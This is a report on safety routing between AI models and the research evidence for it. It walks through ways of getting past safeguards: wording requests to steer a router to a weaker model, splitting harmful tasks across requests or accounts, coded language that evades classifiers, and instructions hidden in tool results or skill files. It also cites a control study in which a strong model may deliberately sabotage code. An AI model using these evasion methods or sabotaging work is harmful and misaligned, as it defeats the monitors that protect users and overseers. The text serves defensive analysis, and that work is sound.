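A company can choose its threshold more reliably with conformal risk control, a statistical method, than by trial and error. The method uses labelled examples, called a calibration set, to find a threshold that keeps the average error rate below a chosen limit.

To limit misses, an operator would first collect n requests that people have confirmed to be dangerous, and run the classifier on all of them. For each possible threshold, the operator would count the misses, k, and then choose the highest threshold for which

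(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable miss rate. The chance of missing the next dangerous request is then at most α. The extra 1 on the top treats that next request as if the classifier had already missed it, which makes up for the limited number of examples.

With 999 examples and a limit of 1%, the threshold can allow up to nine misses. With 99 examples it can't allow any, and with fewer than 99 no threshold meets the condition, so the operator would have to flag everything. A limit of one in a million would need 999,999 examples. If 100 of every million requests to a service were dangerous, it would have to handle about 10 billion requests to collect that many examples. The method is therefore least practical for rare, catastrophic requests, even though a guarantee would be most valuable for them.

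*RACER* (Hao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to routing between seven open models. It starts with an existing router, which scores how well each model is likely to answer a question. RACER converts these scores into a measure of how poorly each model suits the question, and selects every model at or below a threshold, λ. An imaginary eighth model represents the possibility that none of the seven can answer. If RACER selects only that one, it declines to answer. Otherwise, it combines the selected models' answers, for example by a vote.

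An error occurs when the selected group contains no model that answers correctly. RACER uses the lowest λ for which

n / (n + 1) × L(λ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

where L(λ) is the error rate on the calibration set. This is the same condition as before, because n × L(λ) is the number of errors. The paper also proves that, under slightly stronger assumptions, the true error rate is at least α − 2 / (n + 1). With 999 examples and a limit of 10%, it would be between 9.8% and 10%, so RACER doesn't select many more models than it needs to.

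RACER was tested with three routers on questions about school mathematics, general knowledge in English and Chinese, and science. When the limit on the error rate was set at 10%, every router stayed within it. The best version answered 62.1% of questions correctly on average, compared with 57.1% for the best single model and 60.9% for the best router without RACER.

RACER's largest average gain, 3.6 points, was over a router that scored the same as one model, MetaMath-Mistral-7B, on all four tests. That router had apparently sent every question to that model, so it was easy to improve on. RACER added only 1.2 points to the best router and made it slightly worse on the Chinese test. Some of the gain must also come from asking several models instead of one. This costs more, although RACER made up to 58.6% fewer calls than asking all seven models would.

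Hao and colleagues use "risk" to mean the chance of leaving out every correct model, not the risk of harm. Asking several models would be a poor way to handle dangerous requests, because one unsafe model in the group could be enough to give harmful help. A safety router could still use their method of setting the threshold without having models vote.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which roughly means that new requests come from the same source as the calibration set. Attackers break this assumption on purpose. When one wording fails they try another, so their requests next month may look nothing like those the operator collected. Ordinary distribution shift can break it too, and Bhatti and Vaddina's study of routers found that accuracy falls when requests change.

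Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average miss rate. Suppose 5% of dangerous requests are in Hindi, and the classifier misses 10% of those but only 0.5% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is just under 1%, so it meets a 1% limit despite missing far more in Hindi. The operator could calibrate each language separately, but would then need enough dangerous examples in each. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms. If the classifier is poor, meeting a strict limit on misses may require a threshold that flags half of all traffic.

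### Requests outside the expected domains

A router may be able to recognize that a request is unlike anything it was tuned on, even if it can't tell whether the request is dangerous. *Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models* (Šléher, Brach and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability. Routers had to sort questions into law, finance and health, and reject everything else, including hate speech, offensive messages in Danish and Slovak, and ordinary questions about other subjects. The routers had seen no examples of the material they were supposed to reject during training. The table shows some of the results.

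| Router | Correct on law, finance and health | Correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model | 95.7% | 88.0% |
| WideMLP, threshold 0.75 | 93.7% | 73.3% |
| WideMLP, threshold 0.99 | 84.5% | 91.3% |
| ModernBERT, threshold 0.99 | 99.9% | 19.7% |

ModernBERT, a language model trained to classify text, was almost perfect on law, finance and health but accepted about 80% of the unfamiliar requests it should have rejected. An operator who tested it only on those three subjects would have thought it the best router of the four. Its threshold was already 0.99, so it assigned very high confidence to the requests it wrongly accepted.

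WideMLP is a much simpler classifier that looks at which words a request contains but not their order. Raising its threshold made it reject many more unfamiliar requests, including 81% of the Slovak messages, up from 47%, but it handled fewer familiar questions correctly. It took less than 4 milliseconds per request, compared with about 63 for Llama 3.1 8B, so an operator could run it on all traffic with very little added delay.

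The paper also reports poor results for Llama Guard, a model built to detect unsafe text. These are partly due to the test, which counts harmless questions about machine learning as requests to reject, although a safety filter should let them through. Šléher and colleagues also print the same two percentages for Llama Guard's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar questions, which is probably a mistake.

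In a risk router, the equivalent of rejecting an unfamiliar request would be to send it to the more careful tier instead of assuming it is safe. With WideMLP at the higher threshold, up to 15.5% of ordinary questions about law, finance and health could go there too.

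## Can users steer a request to the wrong model?

The unfamiliar requests that Šléher and colleagues used were hard for routers but weren't written to fool them. Some users do try to fool routers by steering, which means wording or arranging requests so that the router picks the model the user wants. People do this for two reasons.

In a service that escalates risky requests, the lowest tier usually has the cheapest model and the weakest safeguards. Someone who wants harmful help may try to reach that model by making a request look routine, because it is more likely to comply. In a service that uses fallback, the same person wants to stay on the strongest model because only that model can do the work, though it may still refuse. Both kinds of steering work by causing the router to miss the risk.

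Steering doesn't require bad intent. A person in distress who liked GPT-4o could learn which words made ChatGPT switch models, and avoid them.

### Why average error rates mislead

A 10% miss rate is an average over many requests, and a user who can retry has a better than 10% chance of getting through. If each new wording had an independent 10% chance, ten wordings would give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 22 would give 90%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a classifier that recognizes the subject may catch every version, or the user may learn from each block. But anyone who finds a wording that works can reuse it or publish it, and the miss rate for that wording is close to 100% until the company notices.

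In the earlier escalation example, the router missed 10% of 10,000 high-risk requests, and total harm was about 38,200. Suppose steering raises the miss rate to 60%. The careful model now gets 4,000 of these requests and fails on 80, while the cheap model gets 6,000 and fails on 1,200. Total harm rises to about 128,200. That is still below the 200,198 that the cheap model would cause alone, but more than six times what the careful model would cause. An operator who added the router to a cheap model is still better off, but one who added it to save money on the careful model gets much more harm than they would have expected from a 10% miss rate.

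Steering also weakens the case for fallback. If it raises the miss rate in the fallback example from 5% to 60%, harmful answers rise from 72.5 to 320. Without steering, routing was the best option if one harmful answer was as bad as 117 to about 42,000 degraded ones. With steering, that range shrinks to about 280 to 3,500. A company that considers a harmful answer 10,000 times as bad as a degraded one would therefore have done best with the router before, but would now do better to give everyone the weak model.

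### A detector for steered requests

In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much steering can change a router's decisions and built a detector to stop it. They consider three threats. An attacker who intercepts other people's requests could add text that sends easy questions to an expensive model, wasting money, or hard questions to a weak model, lowering quality. A malicious user could also add text to their own harmful request to send it to a model less likely to refuse.

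They tested the third threat on four versions of RouteLLM, each of which split 250 harmful prompts about equally between GPT-4o and Mixtral-8x7B, an open model. Most of the prompts already used known tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. GPT-4o alone gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the 250 prompts, and Mixtral alone to 76%. Without steering, the four routers gave harmful answers to between 40% and 45%.

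An attacker who could see the most vulnerable router's scores moved 92% of the prompts that would have gone to GPT-4o away from it. Harmful answers rose from 42.8% to 73.4%, almost as high as Mixtral's rate. On the other three routers, attacks moved fewer than 45% of such prompts. On one of them, the attack that used the most inside knowledge slightly reduced harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that added text tends to make a request look more complex, and these routers send complex requests to the strong model.

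The detector checks each request before it reaches the router. The researchers trained a small language model on pairs of requests, some ordinary and some with steering text added, to judge whether the two were of the same kind. When a new request arrives, the detector compares it with four ordinary ones and blocks it if at least three comparisons show a difference. Comparing pairs produced far fewer false alarms than judging each request alone, which wrongly flagged more than 85% of normal questions on two exam-style tests.

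Detection accuracy was over 99%, and each check took about 0.009 seconds. The paper gives the average false-alarm rate as under 2.5% in its introduction and under 4% in its conclusion. Even a 2.5% rate would block many legitimate requests on a busy service. Half the requests in the tests were steered, but if only one in 1,000 were, that rate would mean about 25 legitimate requests blocked for every steered request caught. An operator could reduce the harm from these errors by sending flagged requests to the careful tier instead of blocking them.

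The results are much more convincing for wasted money than for safety. Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on harmless questions with steering text added, not on their 250 harmful prompts, and they measured whether it stopped requests from being steered towards the expensive model. RouteLLM judges how difficult a request is, not how dangerous. The detector was trained on text from the same three attack methods used to test it, although the exact wording differed. Attackers who knew its internal workings still succeeded about 30% of the time. When a user rewrites a whole request, there is also no separate piece of added text to detect.

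### The Fable 5 bypass

In the best-known case of steering, the Amazon researchers' bypass of Fable 5, the user stayed on the strongest model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the night of June 11, 2026, two days after the model's release, and shared its report on the bypass.

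Anthropic received an export control order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued in calls with officials that the bypass was narrow.

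Weaker models could write the attack demonstration from Amazon's report, and Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could also identify the same software flaws. Kahn (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, examined the bypass and found it easy to use, but argued that Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards with and without the new classifier Anthropic trained to block the technique. According to Anthropic, they considered both versions extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic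 Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The new classifier probably did little to reduce danger, because the requests it flags go to Opus 4.8, one of the models Anthropic had found could do the same work.

The harm from a bypass depends on how much more someone can do with it than without it. Its ease of use matters only if it adds some ability. By this measure, a bypass that makes Fable look for flaws is minor and one that makes it build working attacks is serious, because Mythos 5.1 was about as good as Opus 5 at finding flaws but far better at exploiting them. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for bypasses that includes this gain in ability.

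Disguising a request can also make the model's answers worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly. Its score fell to 49% with one technique that attackers had used to hide requests and answers from classifiers, and to 32.3% with another. Someone who steers a request to the best model this way may get worse help than a weaker model would give to a plain question. The size of the drop varies, though, and the researchers expect attackers to find techniques that reduce performance less.

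Judging a bypass by the ability it adds can understate its risk, because a report covers only what its finders tried. Amazon's researchers found fairly simple flaws, but the same technique might have worked on something harder. A company therefore has to test a new bypass on its most dangerous tasks before dismissing it. Anthropic says the bypass Amazon's researchers used exposed no ability unique to its Mythos-class models.

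A different bypass may have deserved more attention. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports from Fable 5's model card that the UK AI Security Institute got past the safeguards in single exchanges within hours and extended its method to long agent tasks within days. This is compatible with Anthropic's June 12 statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. But Fable's extra ability matters most on long agent tasks, so a bypass that works on them could add far more danger than the one that led to the export controls.

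### Splitting a task

Users can steer a harmful task to the wrong model without disguising it, by splitting it into requests that are each harmless. A burglar might ask for a map of a neighborhood, the date of a local festival and the weight of a particular safe. Many innocent people ask each of these questions, so a router that classifies them one at a time can't flag the burglar without also flagging everyone else who asks. A better classifier of single requests wouldn't help, because only the combination is evidence of a planned burglary.

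Users can also send the pieces of a request to different models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired strong models that refuse harmful requests with weaker open models that often don't. The strong model did the difficult but harmless work, and the weak one did the rest. No safeguard failed, because the strong model never produced anything harmful. The method worked better as either model improved, so the problem is likely to grow as open models improve.

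Risk-tiered routing can give a user this combination within a single service. As designed, the router sends the harmless pieces to the strongest model and the alarming ones to a weaker model. Fallback then prevents harm only if the weaker model refuses the alarming pieces or does them badly.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, measured how much attackers can achieve by splitting up a task. The open model gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of difficult hacking exercises by itself, but it solved 37% to 40% of them when it passed small pieces to OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.2 without revealing their purpose. Criminals already use this method. The paper cites a campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which attackers targeted about thirty victims through Claude Code by dividing the work into small tasks that looked defensive.

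### Comparing the remedies

The most direct response to splitting a harmful task across requests is to judge the whole conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested this on 582 harmful tasks, each split into 3 to 13 requests. At a 10% false alarm rate, a monitor given one message at a time caught 78% of the tasks, while monitors given the whole conversation so far caught 94% to 96%.

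Those monitors often flagged conversations at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as well timed if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the step that completed the task. The two main monitors that read the whole conversation did this in only 17% and 43% of cases, mostly because they flagged too early. An early flag would still let a router switch models before any damage, but the switch would be based on weak evidence. A 10% false-alarm rate is also far too high for a service with millions of users. And because a language model wrote all the test conversations, the results don't show how the monitors would perform against people trying to evade them.

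Splitting a task between accounts can evade even a monitor that reads whole conversations. In one test by Brown and colleagues, such a monitor caught nearly every attack that stayed within one conversation but only about 20% of those spread across accounts. Their alternative gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from all users. When a group accumulates enough suspicion, a language model reads the related conversations together. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, this method caught 65.8% of the attacks, compared with 55% for the best ordinary monitor at the same 1.47% false-alarm rate. It added almost no delay for about 99% of requests.

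This is a real improvement, but a third of the attacks still go undetected. The advantage also shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and a large service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

Closing accounts after repeated flags limits how often someone can try. If a router misses 10% of dangerous requests and the company closes an account after three flags, a user has about a 27% chance of getting a request through before losing the account, compared with near certainty if they can keep trying. But an honest security specialist whose requests trigger false alarms 30% of the time would soon lose their account too, so a person should review the flags before the company closes it. Determined users can also open new accounts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) suggests stricter identity or payment checks, which make new accounts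 harder to open. These measures require the company to store and analyze more of what its users write, and they can't detect parts of a task that someone sends to another company's model.

Checking the answer can catch harm that the request concealed, whichever model the router picked. Anthropic's earlier classifiers judged requests and answers separately, so an answer in coded language could look harmless on its own. Cunningham and colleagues tested a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. People trying to extract help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system. The paper reports this as 2.2 times fewer per attempt, but a rate based on two findings is very uncertain.

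The new classifier needed 50% more computing than the old system. Anthropic later reduced the computing its safeguards needed to about 1% of what the model itself uses, by running a light check on all traffic and a fuller one only on suspicious exchanges. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on that version, which refused only 0.05% of harmless requests in real use.

The equivalent for agents is to check their actions. In tests by Pramod and colleagues, a monitor that judged the agent's actions worked well against split tasks and against instructions hidden in material the agent read, which can arrive after the router has chosen a model. A monitor that judged the content of the conversation did little better than chance on the hidden instructions. Checking answers or actions doesn't help much when each one is harmless by itself.

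The remaining remedy is to make the lowest tier safe enough that users gain very little by reaching it. For the earlier escalation example, the table compares total harm under the original cheap model, which fails on 20% of high-risk requests, with total harm under a better one that fails on 4%.

| Arrangement | Cheap model fails on 20% | Cheap model fails on 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Router, 10% misses | 38,193 | 22,193 |
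| Router, 60% misses | 128,193 | 32,193 |
| Cheap model only | 200,198 | 40,198 |
| Careful model only | 20,099 | 20,099 |

With the better cheap model, a heavily steered router does less harm than the original router did without steering. The improvement applies to every high-risk request that reaches the cheap model, so the operator doesn't have to predict how people will steer. OpenAI made this kind of change when it updated GPT-5 Instant in October 2025. After the update, someone in distress who avoided being switched to another model lost little by staying.

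With fallback, the strongest model receives the requests that appear harmless, so it has to be safe without the router's help. If training cut its rate of harmful help from 50% to 10% in the fallback example, the number of harmful answers under heavy steering would fall from 320 to 80. The training would probably also increase over-refusal, and it wouldn't prevent split tasks, because each piece is harmless on its own and the strong model would still answer it.

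## Does routing beat one well-chosen model in tests?

The examples so far used made-up failure rates, but researchers have also tested routers on recorded answers from real models. Whether the router does better depends heavily on which single model they compare it with.

### Choosing the comparison

Suppose two models each give harmful answers to exactly 20% of requests in the long run. On a test of 100 requests, one might give 17 harmful answers and the other 23. A researcher who picks the first model as the best will record its harm rate as 17%, but its long-run rate is still 20%. The more models the researcher compares, the further the winner's measured rate tends to fall below its long-run rate.

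Shihab and colleagues object to choosing the best fixed model on the same examples used to score the router. This gives the fixed model an advantage over the router, which researchers tune on one set of requests and score on another. In a fair test, researchers would choose the fixed model using the data the router learned from.

Hindsight is even more valuable under distribution shift. Suppose model A has been safer on everything an operator has seen, but model B is safer on a kind of fraud that first appears next month. If the test consists of these fraud requests, a researcher who has the results can choose B, while the operator would have chosen A because all the evidence available at the time favored it.

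Bhatti and Vaddina measured how much this matters for safety. They compared a router with two single models, the one that did the least harm on the test requests and the one that did the least harm on the training requests. An operator can only use the second, but published comparisons do use models chosen in hindsight. For example, *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) judges routers against the single model with the highest average accuracy "in hindsight".

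### How the study worked

For their main results, Bhatti and Vaddina reused published results from tests in which many models had answered the same requests. This let them look up the answer a router would have received by sending a request to any of those models. The most important data came from HELM Safety, which has 44 models' answers to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. Two AI judges had graded every answer, and the study counts an answer as harmful if either judge did.

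The router estimates, from the words in a request, how likely each model is to answer it harmfully. It then gives each model a score:

score = λ × estimated harm on this request + (1 − λ) × the model's average estimated harm

The router sends each request to the model with the lowest score. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the score depends on the estimate for that request rather than the model's average. Suppose model A's average is 20% and model B's is 25%, but on one request the estimates are 40% for A and 30% for B. With λ at 1, the router picks B. With λ at 0.2, A scores 24% and B scores 26%, so the router picks A. With λ at 0, it sends every request to A.

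The researchers divided the seven categories into five groups. They tuned the router and picked the honest choice on four groups, tested both on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group. They therefore always tested the router on kinds of request they hadn't used to tune it. The table shows the average share of harmful answers. For the smaller numbers of models, the researchers drew 200 random sets from the 44.

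| Models available | Hindsight choice | Honest choice | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

With two models, the exact harm rates were 0.1873 for the hindsight choice, 0.2299 for the honest choice and 0.2228 for the router. The router gave 3.6 more harmful answers per 100 requests than the hindsight choice and 0.7 fewer than the honest choice, so whether routing appears to reduce harm depends on which choice it is compared with.

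With all 44 models, even a perfect router could only have tied with the hindsight choice, because in every test group, at least one model had answered all the requests safely. This comparison favors hindsight by allowing a different model for each group. Choosing one model for the whole test, as Li and colleagues do, reduces the advantage of hindsight to between 2.2 and 8.4 points, depending on the number of models.

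### A router that hardly routes

Routing helped a little on average, but the tuned router's median lead over the honest choice was zero for every number of models, because it usually sent every request to that choice. In a second run with pairs of models, it did so in 91.5% of 750 trials.

Even the average lead came almost entirely from choosing a slightly better fixed model, rather than from routing. In the remaining trials, the router mostly picked a different single model and used it for everything. A rule that chose one model by its average estimated harm, without considering individual requests, achieved 98.2% of the router's gain with two models and all of it with more.

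As before, the gain is the share of requests moved times the average change in harm on them. With all 44 models, the router's pick matched the honest choice in three of the five test groups, so those groups added nothing to the gain. In the other two, the router moved every request to another model, which reduced harm there by 7.7 points. Averaged over the five groups, the gain is 0.4 × 7.7, or about 3.1 points.

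The tuning process could set λ anywhere from 0 to 1, but nearly always set it to 0, because taking individual requests into account did not help on categories held back during tuning. This is stronger evidence against this router than a poor score would be, since poor tuning could explain a poor score. It is weaker evidence against routers in general, because this one learned from only about 300 requests at a time and a large AI company could collect far more.

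### Familiar and unfamiliar requests

The router does better when it has seen similar requests before. Bhatti and Vaddina repeated the test with requests divided at random, so that every category appeared in both training and testing. The router's AUROC rose from 0.651 to 0.856. It now beat even the hindsight choice, by 2.4 points with two models and by 1.5 to 3.6 points across the different numbers of models. It also used more than one model in at least 59% of trials.

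If a router has data on 80 requests for copyrighted text, including which models refused them, it can match the 81st to that group and pick one of those models. This is a legitimate advantage if next month's requests will be like last month's, but it doesn't help with a request about an unfamiliar kind of fraud.

An operator with steady traffic, such as a pharmacy chain whose customers ask the same kinds of question all year, has some reason to expect a gain from routing. It would still need to record how each of its models handles each kind of question, and update those records whenever a model changes. The operator of a general chatbot that attracts attackers has less reason to expect a gain, because attackers look for requests that its safeguards don't recognize. Either operator could check whether routing helps by using its data from January to May to tune a router and choose a single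 model, then comparing the two on data from June.

The gap between the two kinds of test depends a lot on the copyright category, which accounts for 100 of the 393 requests. In a comparison of model pairs, unfamiliar categories increased the advantage of hindsight by an average of 4.1 points, but by only 1.1 points once the researchers removed copyright. Reproducing song lyrics is a much less serious failure than helping with a weapon, so the largest effect in the study may provide little evidence about the most dangerous requests.

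### Why a good detector can make a poor router

The researchers estimate that, with λ fixed at 1, the router would have needed an AUROC of about 0.79 with two models, or 0.68 with all 44, to match the honest choice on unfamiliar categories. The version that used only word counts reached 0.65. Replacing word counts with the output of an 8-billion-parameter language model raised this to 0.69, just above the level needed with 44 models.

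These targets are rough guides, because AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks requests for one model, while a router has to rank models for each request. In one simulation with AUROC held at 0.80, changing the spread of the classifier's scores took the router from 1.0 point better than the hindsight choice to 5.5 points worse.

Routing also did worst on the requests that most models handled badly. In a separate analysis with three models available, the researchers grouped requests by how many of the 44 models had answered them harmfully. Moving a request away from the honest choice raised harm by less than 1 point on average for the easiest requests, but by 33 points for the hardest, which 50% to 70% of models had failed. Part of this difference is expected because harm can vary more where failures are common, but the pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

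### Results on other benchmarks

Bhatti and Vaddina checked six more sets of safety results, some of which share models or requests. The table gives averages for pairs of models, in percentage points of harm. The last column shows how much harm a perfect router could avoid compared with the honest choice on unfamiliar requests.

| Test | Hindsight advantage, familiar requests | Hindsight advantage, unfamiliar requests | Most a perfect router could save |
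|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety, harmful requests | 0.26 | 4.54 | 7.97 |
| SORRY-Bench | 0.36 | 0.76 | 1.92 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 4.31 |
| HarmBench | 0.06 | 0.19 | 6.17 |
| HELM Safety, XSTest | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| HELM Safety, SimpleSafetyTests | 0.74 | 0.64 | 1.06 |
| XSTest, graded by people | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

Hindsight made a large difference only on the main HELM test. Three of the seven tests met the statistical criterion the researchers had set in advance for concluding that unfamiliar requests increase the advantage of hindsight. On AIR-Bench, they had predicted an advantage of at least 2 points and found about half a point. Choosing the comparison model without hindsight is still the right practice, but in many tests it would barely change the scores.

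The last column is more encouraging for routing: on HarmBench and AIR-Bench, a perfect router could prevent 4 to 6 harmful answers per 100 requests, and hindsight would hardly distort the comparison. The study includes no results for a real router on either benchmark. The realistic maximum is also lower, because a perfect router avoids chance failures that no real router could predict.

Accuracy tests suggest that real routers achieve only a small part of the possible gain. Shihab and colleagues estimated that perfect routing among eight models would raise accuracy by 9.7 to 30.7 points, depending on the benchmark. They tested eleven routing policies, and their cautious estimate of the best policy's gain included zero.

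Li and colleagues found somewhat better results for routing in a much larger test. With 13 leading models, the best router was up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, the best single model, and could match GPT-5's accuracy for up to 31.7% less money. Several other routers did not beat GPT-5. OpenRouter's commercial router was 24.7% less accurate, although it chose from its own list of models. These comparisons picked the best single model in hindsight, but Bhatti and Vaddina found that this did not put the routers at a disadvantage when all 20 of the benchmark's smaller models were available.

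In the tests with those smaller models, the leading routers performed about equally well, and about as well as using the best model for each dataset. This fits Lee's finding that most of the benefit comes from recognizing the type of task. The routers did badly on questions that only a few models answered correctly. When at most three of the 20 models got a question right, two of the leading routers chose one of those models less than a quarter of the time. If this also holds for safety, a router will often miss the one model that would have handled an unusual request well.

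### Agents and hidden instructions

AgentDojo tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the results their tools return. Bhatti and Vaddina compared 28 combinations of model and settings on 478 scenarios. A perfect router that chose a model before the agent started work would have reduced harm by only one to two percentage points. The tuned router sent every task to the honest choice.

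One reason is that a router reads the user's request, which is harmless in these scenarios. "Summarize my unread messages" looks the same whether or not one of the messages contains an attack. The other reason is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet caused harm in only 0.2% of scenarios, compared with about 1% for the next best combination, so there was almost no harm left for a router to prevent. Routing can't reduce harm when one model is safest on everything, as calculated earlier.

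The data therefore can't show what would happen if several models had different weaknesses. When the researchers removed the safest combinations, a router beat the honest choice by 2.9 points of harm but completed 6.5 percentage points fewer tasks. They don't count this as evidence for routing, because they used the test results to decide what to remove. It does suggest that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's dominance partly explains the poor result on the full data.

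Adding a defence to a vulnerable model made a much larger difference. The strongest defence in the data cut GPT-4o's harm rate from 0.477 to 0.068. But GPT-4o was far more vulnerable than the best model, and replacing it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cut harm even more. Bhatti and Vaddina's own figures therefore don't support their conclusion that defences matter more than the choice of model. An operator that has to keep GPT-4o should add the defence, one that is free to change models should start by picking a better one, and neither has much reason to build a router first.

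### Deciding after the agent has started

A system could wait until the agent has read the hidden instructions before deciding whether to bring in another model. Bhatti and Vaddina trained a monitor to predict harm partway through a task. Its AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.81 once the malicious instructions appeared. But seeing the attack didn't help when both the tasks and the types of attack were new to the monitor, and its AUROC stayed at about 0.70.

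Another option is to rely on the agent to notice the attack. In a newer set of tests, attackers hid instructions in skill files, which agents load to learn how to do a task. Harm followed in 0.4% of runs where the agent remarked on the malicious content and 63% of runs where it didn't. Escalating whenever the agent stays silent would seem sensible.

Two of the five models never remarked on an attack and a third almost never did, so this rule would escalate 94% to 98% of tasks. The operator might as well use the second model from the start. Attackers can also influence whether an agent notices an attack. An attacker who knew the target was GPT-5.4 could reduce the share of attacks it remarked on from 22.6% to 3.0% by choosing among published attack wordings.

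The study also tested systems that gave most AgentDojo tasks to a cheap model and escalated the ones that looked risky. Thirteen of these did slightly less harm than the best arrangement of fixed models with the same planned budget, while completing at least 70% of tasks. In twelve of them, the cheap model did no harm on its own in the same tests, so escalation had nothing to prevent. The other used Command R+ as its cheap model, which caused harm in 5.9% of scenarios alone and 0.3% with escalation. Escalation clearly worked there, but the system only matched the harm rate of the honest choice, so its advantage over that choice was its lower cost.

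None of these experiments switched models in the middle of a live attack, and Bhatti and Vaddina found no published study that had. Combining recordings of two models can't replace such a test. In Gonuguntla's experiments on programming tasks, about three-quarters of agents that switched models early took a different action at the next step.

### Evidence in favor of routing

These harm rates don't count refusals of harmless requests. Of HELM's 44 models, the one with the lowest harm rate refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate, and only seven models refused them more often. An operator who chose it for safety alone would turn away many people with innocent questions. This trade-off gives a router its best chance of beating every fixed model, as in the earlier fallback example. Bhatti and Vaddina measured both kinds of failure but did not test whether a router could reduce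 them together.

Overman and Bayati (2025) came closer to such a test in *Conformal Arbitrage*. They used 3,552 prompts, each with two existing answers, one that people had judged more helpful and one they had judged safer. GPT-4.1 was told to ignore safety and score both answers for helpfulness. If one answer's score led by more than a threshold, the system used that answer. Otherwise, a safety rule picked the less harmful one. The researchers set the threshold with conformal risk control, the calibration method described earlier.

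The system's average harm stayed within the limit at all six limits tested, and the system kept more of the helpful answers than a random mix of the two approaches with the same harm. It did this by prioritizing safety where doing so would lose little helpfulness. A random mix is a reasonable comparison because neither approach was both safer and more helpful than the other.

The test was easy in other ways. The safety rule used people's severity ratings of the answers, so it could always identify the safer one, but no real model has that information. The system only chose between finished answers. The researchers also split the prompts at random, the condition that favored routing in the HELM data. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) reports controlled error rates on 35 datasets with similar calibration, but leaves distribution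 shift to future work.

A second experiment by Overman and Bayati shows that beating a random mix of models is easier than beating the best single model. On questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4.1 was right 83.3% of the time and the much cheaper GPT-4.1 nano 55.9%. A router allowed to lose up to 10 points of accuracy scored 76.6%, about 3 points more than a random mix at the same cost. It was about a third cheaper than GPT-4.1 but 6.7 points less accurate.

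Other favorable results come from systems that route something slightly different. SafeRoute chooses between a small and a large safety classifier, using the large one only for difficult inputs. Xue and colleagues report that this keeps accuracy high with less computation. It is a good way to run a detector, but the choice of classifier doesn't change which model answers the user. PrimeGuard, by Manczak and colleagues, routes requests within a single model, so an operator could apply the same idea without maintaining several. Bhatti and Vaddina report that it cut successful attacks from 100% to 8% without making the model less helpful, a far larger improvement than any router in their own study achieved.

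Outside language models, Lassance and De Bock tested two rules for choosing between ordinary classifiers, on data with some deliberately wrong labels. The rules beat the best single classifier, which the researchers had chosen without using the test results, on 9 and 12 of 15 datasets respectively. So routing can beat a fairly chosen single model, at least when nobody is trying to manipulate the routing.

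However, routing did worse than a single model would have in one version of an experiment by Wen and colleagues. The experiment divided programming tasks between a strong model that might deliberately sabotage its work and a weaker model that the researchers trusted. In that version, which used a weak monitor, the system kept 17.9% of the strong model's usefulness and was safe 99.1% of the time. Using GPT-3.5 for everything would have kept about half of the usefulness with complete safety. Wen and colleagues concluded that such systems need strong trusted models.

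Kassem and colleagues found that cost routers sent harmful prompts to a weak model. This is evidence against using those routers for safety, but we can infer little from it about routers built for safety. Bhatti and Vaddina searched for published tests of safety routing that included a best fixed model and released the result for each request. They found none, so nobody outside the original teams can check whether routing would still do well in a fairer comparison.

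### Limits of the evidence

The size of the main HELM result depends on who grades the answers, and the two AI judges agreed on only 82.8% of them. With all 44 models available, the router did 3.1 points less harm than the honest choice when an objection from either judge counted, 1.0 point less when only the Llama judge's objections counted, and no less when only the GPT judge's counted. Under each judge, the tuned router still nearly always ended up using one model. Hindsight's advantage on unfamiliar requests also held under both judges when two, three or five models were available.

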